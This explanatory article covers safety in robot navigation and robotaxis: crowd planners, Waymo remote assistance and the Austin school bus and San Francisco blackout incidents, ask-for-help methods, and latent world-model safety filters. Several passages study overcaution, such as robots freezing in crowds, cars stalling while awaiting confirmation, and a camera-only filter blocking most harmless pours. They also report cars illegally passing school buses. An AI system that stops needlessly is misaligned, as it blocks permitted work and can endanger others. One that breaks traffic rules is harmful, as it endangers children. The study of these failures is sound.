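| Lightest | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
| Light to medium | 29 of 57 (51%) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |
| Dense | 36 of 42 (86%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Densest | 15 of 16 (94%) | 11 of 14 (79%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| All | 80 of 126 (63%) | 25 of 89 (28%) | 21 of 108 (19%) |

The totals overstate the benefit of joint prediction, because the planners encountered different crowds. The lightest crowds accounted for 9% of the non-cooperative planner's runs and 36% of the simpler joint planner's. If both joint planners had encountered the same mix of crowds as the non-cooperative one, and failed at the rates in the table, about 43% of runs with the simpler joint planner and 32% with the fuller one would have been unsafe. The fuller one would then have had half as many unsafe runs as the non-cooperative planner, instead of less than a third as many.

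Other reasons for caution are that Trautman judged his own planners and that, as he acknowledges, his presence near the robot probably influenced the crowd. The room also affected the results, because the non-cooperative planner often sent the robot along the edge of the test area, where its steering wasn't precise enough to keep it clear of the walls.

The reactive planner, by contrast, hardly moved until the crowd thinned, and it made no progress at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre. People steering the robot did better than the planners at every density, so better planning could probably have prevented some of the failures.

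### Learned planners on real robots

Newer planners often learn from simulations or video how to move among people. *CoopUQ* (2026) tested a planner trained in simulation on real robots in four everyday settings, with pedestrians who had not been told to avoid them. Its success rate was 100% with one pedestrian, 94% with two and 88% with three. A comparison planner that reacted to hidden pedestrians only once they were fully visible averaged 58%. When people surrounded the robot and blocked its way, the new planner could still drive it into a wall, as the non-cooperative planner did in the cafeteria.

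*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) tested a four-legged robot in scripted encounters with people. Using the learned planner, the robot reached its goal in 9 of 10 trials without hitting a fixed object or coming within 0.3 m of a person. A standard planner, which treated people as obstacles and ignored their speed, succeeded in 5 of 10. With so few trials, if the two planners were equally good, the learned one would still lead by at least this much about 7% of the time.

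Trials like these are weak evidence about a lunchtime crowd. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities or test the planner at densities other than those used to develop it.

### Who goes first?

Joint prediction still leaves some uncertainty because people predict the robot while it predicts them, and by Wolpert's theorem two independent predictors can't both be guaranteed to predict each other correctly. Suppose a robot and a person arrive together at a doorway wide enough for only one. Either could go first while the other waits. Both outcomes are stable, since neither side would gain by changing its action alone, and even a perfect measurement of their positions and speeds may not reveal which will happen.

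The robot can reduce this uncertainty by showing what it will do next, for example by slowing down early or turning clearly to one side. In the cafeteria, when someone blocked the robot with the joint planner, it kept turning on the spot to look for a way through. Trautman found this easier for people to interpret than the behaviour of the reactive robot, which stopped completely, so that it could have been either switched off or waiting for them. However, at the start of one run, a diner noticed the turning and made a game of stepping in front of the robot whichever way it faced.

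### When people learn how the robot behaves

People who encounter the same robot every day can learn how it behaves. If it always yields, they may stop making room for it, so a model trained on their earlier behaviour will be wrong. Engineers can retrain the model, but the new version will change how the robot drives, and people may adapt again.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence the outcome they are about. Let θ stand for the settings of a model, and D(θ) for the data that people produce when they respond to decisions based on it. Each round of retraining chooses

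θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the difference between two models by at most εβ/γ, so the difference shrinks towards zero if this number is below 1. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, and the condition becomes ε < 1. The bridge app whose announcements settled at 50% met this condition, with ε = 0.6.

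Suppose a robot's model predicts that a share θ of people will let it through a doorway first. The higher the prediction, the more boldly the robot drives, and the more people let it through. If the actual share is 0.2 + 0.5θ, a prediction that starts at 80% falls to 60%, 50% and 45% with successive rounds of retraining, and settles at 40%.

If people react more strongly, the result can depend on where the model starts. Suppose the actual share is 1.5θ − 0.25, kept between 0 and 1. A model that starts at 60% climbs to 100% within four rounds, and the robot always pushes ahead, while one that starts at 40% falls to zero, and the robot always waits.

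Retraining may also never settle. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts at least ½ and always 1 if it predicts less. A crowd might behave like this if people blocked a robot that pushed ahead because it expected them to step aside, but made way for one that hesitated. Retraining would then alternate between predicting that everyone will step aside and predicting that nobody will.

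A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where the only stable model's loss can exceed the best model's by any amount. Accurate predictions don't guarantee good behavior either, because a robot could predict perfectly that everyone will jump out of its way.

Perdomo and colleagues' theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which isn't true while people are still forming habits. They tested it on simulated loan applicants. The doorway formulas here are only illustrations, so to apply the condition to a real robot, an engineer would have to measure how much people's behaviour changes when the robot's does.

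### Who bears the risk?

A robot that relies on people to step aside makes them partly responsible for avoiding a collision. Some people can't step aside, for example because they haven't seen the robot or can't move quickly. Trautman replies that a joint planner predicts cooperation only at first, and steers around a person who doesn't cooperate.

The robot may have little time to find out that its planner is wrong about someone. If a person walks at 1.3 m/s towards a robot moving at 0.3 m/s, they close a 2 m gap in 1.25 seconds, and Trautman's robot needed about half a second to stop from full speed. Even after it stops, a person who hasn't noticed it can walk into it. Its low speed limits the harm from such mistakes, but a faster robot would need to give way earlier.

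A designer could instead assume the worst about everyone, as some robotaxi planners do about hidden pedestrians, and stop the robot whenever a collision is possible. But stopping doesn't always make people safer. In the simulations in *TASC* (2026), most collisions happened when pedestrians walked into a robot they had seen. A rule that stopped the robot when a collision was less than 0.5 seconds away prevented only 6–15% of them.

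With a threshold of two seconds and ten pedestrians, the rule raised the collision rate to 30.9%, because people walked into the stopped robot. The robot ran out of time in 14.0% of runs. These rates depend on how readily the simulated pedestrians give way, and real people might avoid a stopped robot more often.

A robot can also leave the choice to the person. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes earlier work in which a robot at a narrow passage waits out of the way until a person has passed, and another example in which a robot asks two people who are talking for permission to go between them. Waiting takes time, and some tests would count it as a failure. *HiCrowd* (2026), for example, measures freezing as the share of time steps in which the robot stands still, so a robot that waits for people to pass gets a worse score than one that keeps moving and makes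 them step aside.

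## Robotaxis that ask a person what they are seeing

Robotaxis also get help from people, who work in distant offices. When a Waymo car's software cannot confidently identify something, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that agents answer specific requests and that the car's software can use or reject their advice. The agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Half of them work in the Philippines and the rest in the United States. Only a special team in the United States can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

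### The school bus in Austin

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms. Under Texas law, drivers who approach a bus showing these signals must stop and stay stopped.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, uses video to reconstruct what happened next. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. There was no crash.

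The car would have obeyed the law if it had waited until the bus retracted its stop arms. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No". Senator Edward J. Markey's office asks in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, its report on seven self-driving vehicle companies, whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. That seems unlikely, because messages between Waymo's cars and its US agents typically take 0.15 seconds each way, and the stop arms were out for much longer. The office also asks why the car followed the advice, since all seven companies had told the office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous instructions.

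### A recall for a different fault

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses illegally for months, at least partly because of a software fault unrelated to human agents. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of its way.

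Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and of no collisions linked to the fault. Waymo believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

By 5 December, Austin's school district had counted 20 violations in that school year, and a district spokesperson said the twentieth citation came after the correction, CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The NTSB is also investigating a case from 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating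 another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA said that it had opened a recall query into 2,895 cars to assess whether the correction was adequate, The Straits Times reports. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. There may still have been violations, because a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. The first known case of the software fault, in September 2025, led to no citation.

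The correction could not have stopped a human agent from giving a wrong answer. NHTSA therefore has to find out how many of the later incidents came from the old fault, how many from agents' wrong answers, and how many from something else.

### How much should a "no" count?

The agent acts as another sensor and, like the one in the door example, is sometimes wrong. Waymo doesn't publish its agents' error rates, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the bus's signals are active. An agent who answers correctly 98% of the time, whether or not the signals are active, answers "no".

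The probability that the signals are active and the agent is wrong is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, and the probability that they are inactive and the agent is right is 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. If the agent says the signals are inactive, the chance that they are active is therefore 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or 15.5%.

Whether the car should drive on depends on the harm each mistake would do. Suppose passing a bus with active signals is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly for a bus without them. If p is the chance that the signals are active, the car should drive on only if

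1,000p < 1 − p,

which means that p must be below about 0.1%. At 15.5%, the car should stay where it is.

Each independent "no" divides the odds that the signals are active by 0.98/0.02 = 49.

| Independent "no" answers | Car starts 90% sure | Car starts 50% sure | Car starts 4% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 4% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 2.0% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 0.0008% | 0.00004% |

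A car that starts at 90% confidence needs three "no" answers before it may drive on. Three agents who look at the same blurred picture might all make the same mistake, so their answers would be weaker evidence than the table suggests. Agents may also do worse on real questions than in tests, because cars send them only the cases that are difficult for the software.

With these numbers, one answer can change the car's decision only if the probability it assigned to active signals before asking is between about 0.002% and 4.7%. Above that range, the car should wait even after a "no", so it gains nothing by asking a single agent. If Waymo's figures are similar, the car in Austin either had very little evidence of active signals or gave the agent's answer too much weight. A designer could prevent the second mistake by having the car accept a "yes" at once but ignore a "no" while its cameras detect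 an extended stop arm.

### Deciding when to ask

These calculations need accurate probabilities, but a neural network can give a wrong answer a very high confidence score. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns unreliable confidence scores into a list of plausible answers, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. In their method, called KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a score between 0 and 1. KnowNo then decides whether to ask for help as follows:

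1. Beforehand, collect N example situations and have a person mark the right action in each.
2. For each example, calculate κ = 1 − f(x, y), where f(x, y) is the model's score for the right action y in situation x. A high κ means that the model gave the right action a low score.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate ε. Sort the values of κ from lowest to highest, and let q̂ be the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
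4. In a new situation, keep every action with a score of at least 1 − q̂. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

With 19 examples and a failure rate of 15%, q̂ is the 17th lowest value, since (19 + 1) × 0.85 = 17. If that value is 0.7, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, the robot keeps both options and asks. If they score 0.9 and 0.05, it keeps only the plastic bowl and uses it without asking.

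The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In at least 17 cases out of 20 it is no higher than q̂, so the right action stays on the list. In general,

P(the right action is on the list) ≥ 1 − ε.

The method doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate. A worse model leaves more actions on the list, so the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model, PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen tasks, the share of tasks in which the robot asked for help rose from 67% to 86%, and the method still met its target.

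The basic guarantee holds on average over all the sets of examples that someone might have collected. Ren and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would hold for their own set of 400 examples with 99% probability, so they calibrated more strictly. Promising a failure rate of 15% then requires an ε of about 11%. In tasks with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so they ranked whole sequences by the model's lowest score for a right action.

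They tested the method on real robots, with tasks that they had deliberately made ambiguous.

| Task and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting toy food, no help | none | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, no help | none | 62% | 51% | never |

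A simpler method, which added up the model's scores without calibration, asked for help in 72% of the sorting steps and 81% of the kitchen tasks to get the same share of plans right. In the kitchen, the robot planned more tasks correctly than it completed, because the guarantee covers the choice of an action but not whether the arm can carry it out.

The guarantee is also an average over situations. If 1% of situations involved a school bus, a robot could make the wrong choice in every one of them and still meet an 85% guarantee. Guaranteeing a much lower failure rate requires much more data. For a guarantee of at most one failure in 100,000, a designer needs at least 99,999 examples. With fewer, the position in step 3 would be past the end of the list, and the robot would have to ask every time.

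Much stronger language models have since replaced the ones in these tests, but the guarantee still assumes that new situations resemble the examples and that the person who answers is right. The agent in Austin was wrong. Three weeks earlier, a power cut in San Francisco had put Waymo's cars in a situation unlike ordinary driving.

### Hundreds of cars with the same question

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The requests piled up, and some cars stood still while they waited for an answer.

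Waymo later testified, according to The Voice of San Francisco, that most cars managed without help at first, but that by evening their requests were increasingly overloading the agents. The electricity company had also estimated that power would return sooner than it did. At about 5.55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and began to park its cars or call them back.

In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops during the worst of the power cut that lasted at least two minutes and left a car unable to proceed without help. In more than 96% of them, the car later drove on by itself. In the rest, workers had to fetch it. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives the figure as more than 1,500 robotaxis, but Waymo counted stops, and one car may have stopped several times.

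Waymo told the regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), lists at least three. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. An emergency dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline spent 53 minutes on hold.

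A queue calculation shows how this can happen even if a company has plenty of agents for an ordinary day. Apart from the 70 agents and 3,000 cars, the numbers are invented, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their vehicles need help. Suppose each car asks for help about once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. The agents then receive about 50 requests a minute, and an average of 25 agents are busy at once. If the requests are independent, the number of busy agents typically varies by about √25 = 5. The company has 45 more agents than the average number busy, which is nine times that variation, so a car almost never has to wait.

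Now suppose the power fails in a city with 800 of these cars, and each of them has a question after every two minutes of driving. The 70 agents can answer at most 140 requests a minute. If a car waits W minutes from request to answer, each car in that city asks once every 2 + W minutes, and each of the other 2,200 cars once every 60 + W minutes. The queue stops growing when

800/(2 + W) + 2,200/(60 + W) = 140,

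which gives W ≈ 5.5 minutes. At any moment, about 590 of the 800 cars are standing still, waiting for answers that take 30 seconds to give. If all the cities share one queue, about 185 cars elsewhere are waiting too.

The company would need about 180 agents to answer every question immediately, and most of them would be idle on a normal day. But if the cars in the city with the outage sent questions a quarter as often, the original 70 agents could keep up. The questions all have the same cause, so knowing that the power is out across the district could settle many of them.

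Waymo made a change of this kind by sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when the service was young, and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said it could now bring in more staff during major incidents, but did not say how many.

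Shared information can also spread a mistake. If the cars received a false report of a power cut, they might all become less cautious at once. The school bus fault spread similarly, because one software release put it in more than 3,000 cars. Human drivers don't all acquire the same new fault in the same month, although they often pass school buses illegally, as five other vehicles did in Austin that morning.

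### When stopping is dangerous

In Fortune (2025), Koopman said that self-driving cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. He called the events in San Francisco an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a fault in the cars' software. One car stopping on a quiet street does little harm, but the harm grows when many cars stop together. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, human agents may have to move certain cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

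How long a car should wait for help depends on what it is asking. In Austin, waiting would have delayed the car by seconds or minutes, and driving on could have killed a child. At a dark junction, a car that stops, looks and takes its turn runs a much smaller risk. Suppose a human agent's confirmation would prevent one crash in every million crossings, and a crash is as bad as 1,000 hours of delay. Waiting is then worthwhile for up to 3.6 seconds, which is 1,000 hours divided by a million. If ten vehicles are stuck behind the car, eleven are delayed, so the limit falls to about a third of a second.

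A car that receives no answer about a school bus should therefore stay put, while one at a junction where the traffic lights are out should soon cross with care or pull over. The car must be able to do either without a working connection. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut in San Francisco also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could be a danger in an earthquake, flood or fire. Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles usually pull over if they can't reach an agent in time, but a car in the middle of a gridlocked junction may have no room to do so.

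San Francisco's emergency and fire departments want Waymo's software to receive their notices of areas to avoid directly, so that its cars stay away from emergencies. At the March hearing, Waymo's representative would not commit to this. Since 1 July 2026, a California law has required robotaxi companies to run a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. The call helps only if that person can move the car, and the fire department's deputy chief told the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't.

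## A kitchen robot whose camera cannot show heat or touch

A robotaxi can ask a person for help only when its software registers that something is unclear. A robot that has learned about the world from camera images may not represent anything a camera can't show, so it can be wrong about such things without registering any uncertainty. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2026) studied this problem in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, using a robot arm and two tasks based on cooking. In one, the arm had to hold a pan of wax over a hotplate without letting the wax overheat. In the other, it had to tilt an opaque bottle over a plate without spilling rice, although the bottle was sometimes empty. An ordinary colour camera can't show how hot the wax is or whether the bottle contains rice.

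### A world in 544 numbers

In conventional control, an engineer chooses the variables that make up the state. If those variables include a pan's temperature but the robot has no thermometer, the robot still represents the temperature as an unknown and can assign probabilities to its possible values.

A latent world model learns its own variables from recordings. One neural network, the encoder, compresses each observation into a list of numbers called the latent state. Another predicts how these numbers will change under each action. During training, a decoder rebuilds the images from the latent state as closely as it can, which trains the encoder to keep the information this requires. In the wax task, each colour image contained 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values each), and the latent state had 544. Kim and colleagues trained this model on 180 recordings of a person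 moving the pan up and down by remote control.

With such a model, nobody has to write equations for melting wax or flowing rice. The robot can also test actions before carrying them out by running a rollout, in which it feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) warns that faulty predictions can be catastrophic in uses such as driving.

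Kim and colleagues consider information that never enters the model. If a hot pan and a cool pan look the same, and their later images also look the same, training doesn't force the encoder to give them different numbers. The latent state then contains no variable for temperature, so the robot can't represent any uncertainty about it.

### How the safety filter works

A safety filter lets an ordinary task controller run the robot and overrides it only when necessary. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier, ℓ(z), which gives a positive number if the latent state z is safe and a negative one if a failure has occurred. This isn't enough to prevent failures, because a state can be safe now and still lead to a failure that no action can stop. The filter therefore also needs a value function:

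Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(z), max Q(z′, a′)}.

Here z′ is the state that follows action a, and the maximum is over all possible next actions a′. Q(z, a) is the smallest safety margin the robot will ever have if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The filter allows the task controller's action if Q for that action is above a threshold ε. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest Q.

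Suppose the wax must stay below 72 °C, and its safety margin is the number of degrees below that limit. Each step on the hotplate warms the wax by 1 °C. After the arm lifts the pan, the wax warms by one more degree and then cools. At 70 °C, lifting the pan takes the wax to 71 °C, so Q is 1. Leaving the pan on for one more step takes the wax to 71 °C, and lifting the pan then takes the wax to 72 °C, so Q is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter makes the arm lift the pan at 70 °C, when the classifier still labels the state safe.

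Kim and colleagues' program learned Q by trial and error inside the world model, so Q's values depend on the model's predictions. If the model has no information about heat, the filter can't calculate how soon it must act.

### Hot wax and hidden rice

In the wax trials, the task controller left the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating. A filter with both a colour camera and a thermal camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter with only the colour camera failed to lift it in 17. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap: the robot's observations don't show whether it is violating a safety limit now.

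The rice task has what Kim and colleagues call a prediction gap. A failure meant more than five grains had visibly left the bottle, so the camera could detect a spill once it happened, but before then a full bottle looked just like an empty one. They tipped a full bottle 50 times with the filter's interventions switched off. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had estimated the chance of a spill at below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

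The pouring filter was simpler than the one for wax. It simulated the next 16 actions, about a second of movement, and found the highest chance of a spill during them. If this was below a threshold, the robot carried out the first eight actions and the filter checked again. Otherwise, the arm stopped.

### Two pans that look the same

Suppose a robot is warming two pans that produce identical images. One is at 60 °C and must stay on the hotplate to finish cooking, and the other is at 71 °C and must come off at once. A controller that uses only the present image can't tell the pans apart, so it lifts each with the same probability p. It wrongly lifts the cooler pan with probability p and wrongly leaves the hotter one on with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 100% regardless of the network's size or training, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

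A partial clue helps only a little. If 10% of hot pans visibly smoke and cool pans never do, the controller can lift every smoking pan. It still cannot tell the remaining hot pans from cool ones, so the two error rates add up to at least 90%.

Memory can help much more. If every pan starts at 20 °C and warms by half a degree per second, a robot with a clock knows that a pan is at 60 °C after 80 seconds and 71 °C after 102 seconds. But if people sometimes hand the robot a pan that is already at 40 °C, it has to lift every pan before 64 seconds have passed to keep them all below 72 °C. A pan that started at 20 °C will not yet have reached 52 °C, so the robot burns nothing but undercooks some of the food.

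Kim and colleagues' wax model carried information forward from earlier images, but this did not make up for the lack of a thermometer. They simulated a vehicle on a round hotplate to examine what can go wrong. The vehicle heats up on the plate and cools down after it leaves. A thermal image shows its heat at all times, but in a colour image it looks burnt only after it has left the plate. The filter trained on thermal and colour images drove the vehicle off the plate before it overheated. The filter trained only on colour images stopped it on the plate, because it had learned to avoid visible burns, which appeared in its training images only after the vehicle left the plate.

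### Measuring the gaps

Kim and colleagues propose a test for each gap that engineers can run on recordings, before a robot acts. For estimation gaps, they measure how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label Y, in bits, and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains after the observation X. If one recorded moment in ten is unsafe, H(Y) is 0.47 bits. An observation that removes 22% of that entropy leaves 0.37 bits.

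To estimate the reduction, they trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output and measured how well it predicted the labels.

| Observation | Wax: uncertainty removed | Wax: labels correct | Rice: uncertainty removed | Rice: labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 22% | 87% | 96% | 99% |
| Thermal or touch sensor | 80% | 97% | 22% | 84% |
| Both | 85% | 98% | 97% | 99.5% |

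The colour camera's 87% accuracy for wax is a poor measure of how well it detects danger, because most moments are safe and a classifier can score well by rarely predicting danger. The estimate that colour images contain 22% of the information about the wax label is a clearer measure of the problem. These information estimates are lower bounds, since a better classifier might extract more from the same images. For example, Kim and colleagues calculated the wax labels from the thermal images, so a thermal image must contain 100% of the information about its label, but the estimate is only 80%.

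This test can't detect a prediction gap. In the rice task, the camera removes 96% of the uncertainty about whether a spill has happened, but this figure doesn't measure whether the spill could have been predicted from the camera's images. To test for prediction gaps, Kim and colleagues gave each model three moments from a recording, had it predict 16 steps ahead without further images, and compared its safety predictions with what happened.

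For wax, the camera-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with thermal images. In one recording of the arm lifting the pan, the camera-only model predicted that lifting would cause a failure. Such predictions give a filter little basis for lifting the pan. Overall, the camera-only model was right in 83% of cases. Always answering "safe" would have been right in about 90%, because only about 10% of the cases were unsafe.

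For rice, the two models had almost the same overall accuracy, about 98%. In the few cases where they disagreed, the model with touch was right 75% of the time. Overall accuracy alone would have hidden a gap that made a large difference on the real robot. The average probably includes many moments when the bottle was upright or had already spilled, which are easy to classify.

### What another sensor can fix

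A thermal camera closed the estimation gap in the wax task, and Kim and colleagues found that the robot needed it only during training. They trained a third wax model to reconstruct both colour and thermal images from colour images alone. Using this model's filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as low as 80%.

This training couldn't add information to the colour images, which removed only 15% of the uncertainty about safety by the same measure as in the table. The model apparently learned how lifting changes the temperature, but not how to read the temperature itself. As a result, the filter without a thermal camera took over earlier than necessary, at an average of about 67 °C, compared with about 71 °C for the filter with one. Its takeover temperatures also had a spread almost three times as wide.

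For the rice task, Kim and colleagues kept the same model and adjusted the filter's threshold. They used conformal prediction, the statistical method that robots used to decide when to ask for help, to let through at most about 12% of the movements that would cause a spill. To meet that limit, the camera-only robot had to stop whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2%, while the robot with touch could continue until it reached 24%. They then tested each filter in 50 runs with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

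| Filter | Full bottle: robot spilled rice | Empty bottle: robot completed the pour |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

The camera-only filter stopped 82% of the harmless pours. A better threshold couldn't have avoided this, for the same reason as in the example of the two pans. If full and empty bottles look the same until rice comes out, a camera-only filter has to allow pouring about equally often for both. Limiting spills to about 12% then also limits harmless pours to about 12%, and the measured rates of 14% and 18% are close to that.

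Touch also narrowed the prediction gap, because the bottle was either full or not before the robot tilted it, and a suitable sensor could detect which. This kind of gap differs from an estimation gap mainly in when the failure becomes visible. But even with touch, the filter still stopped 40% of the harmless pours and allowed as many spills as before.

Some prediction gaps can't be closed because no sensor can detect a cause that doesn't exist yet. If someone bumps the robot's arm halfway through a pour, the robot could not have predicted the bump from any measurement of the bottle. Other causes already exist, but the robot can't measure them until it is too late, such as how well an oily spatula grips an egg. In either case, the filter has to act early enough to allow for both outcomes.

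### Planning against the worst plausible outcome

Engineers can handle unpredictable outcomes by designing a filter for the worst case, as they do with some planners for self-driving cars. They normally specify the possible disturbances in physical terms, such as the strongest gust of wind. But the numbers in a latent world model have no agreed physical meaning, so engineers can't tell which changes to them correspond to something that could happen.

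Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, propose a method for this called LUCID. Their world model predicts a probability distribution for the next latent state instead of a single value. If the same tilt sometimes drops an egg neatly on a plate and sometimes flips it over, the distribution should reflect both outcomes. LUCID adds an adversary, a network that shifts the predicted distribution towards failure. Two limits keep the result plausible:

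- The shifted distribution must stay close to the original one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two bell curves of equal width σ, this is d²/2σ², where d is the distance between their centres. If the model predicts that an egg will slide 4 cm, with a σ of 1 cm, a limit of 2 lets the adversary move the centre to anywhere between 2 and 6 cm.
- The next state must resemble states from the training recordings. This prevents the adversary from inventing impossible events.

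Seo and Bajcsy set both limits by conformal prediction on recordings that they had kept out of training. Their program then trains the safe controller and the adversary against each other. The value function becomes

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max min E[V(z′)]},

where the controller chooses the action that makes the expected future value E[V(z′)] as high as possible, and the adversary chooses the plausible prediction that makes it as low as possible.

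They first tested LUCID on a simulated car whose steering could reverse at random. Since they knew the car's equations, they could calculate exactly which states were unsafe. An ordinary filter, which averages over the model's predictions, classified 13% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.6% for LUCID. Without the limit on unfamiliar states, LUCID was far too cautious and classified 38% of the safe states as unsafe.

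In a harder simulation, a robot arm tilted one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The mass, friction and bounciness of the sliding block varied between runs, and the robot couldn't measure them. Seo and Bajcsy then fixed these properties, which made the physics deterministic, and repeated the test with newly trained models and controllers. Runs that neither succeeded nor failed ran out of time.

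| Task controller | Filter | Varying physics: success / failure | Fixed physics: success / failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by trial and error | none | 44% / 54% | 43% / 56% |
| | ordinary | 45% / 54% | 60% / 39% |
| | LUCID | 73% / 19% | 81% / 18% |
| Trained by imitation | none | 55% / 42% | 47% / 51% |
| | ordinary | 56% / 40% | 57% / 35% |
| | LUCID | 63% / 24% | 66% / 25% |

With fixed physics, the same starting position and actions always led to the same result. The model's predictions were still uncertain because differences in a block's angle or position too small to see clearly in the images could change the outcome. Seo and Bajcsy attribute the uncertainty both to this partial view and to the model's approximations, and the test doesn't separate the two. Sharper cameras or a better model might remove much of it, but a robot can't get either while it is already tilting the block.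 LUCID reduced failures in this test too, which suggests that a filter can guard against uncertainty without identifying its source.

Planning for the worst slows the robot down. In another test, Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations, each under 20 different physics settings. Without a filter, 47% of the replays failed and 33% succeeded. With LUCID, failures fell to 11%, but successes rose only to 34%, so more than half of the replays timed out.

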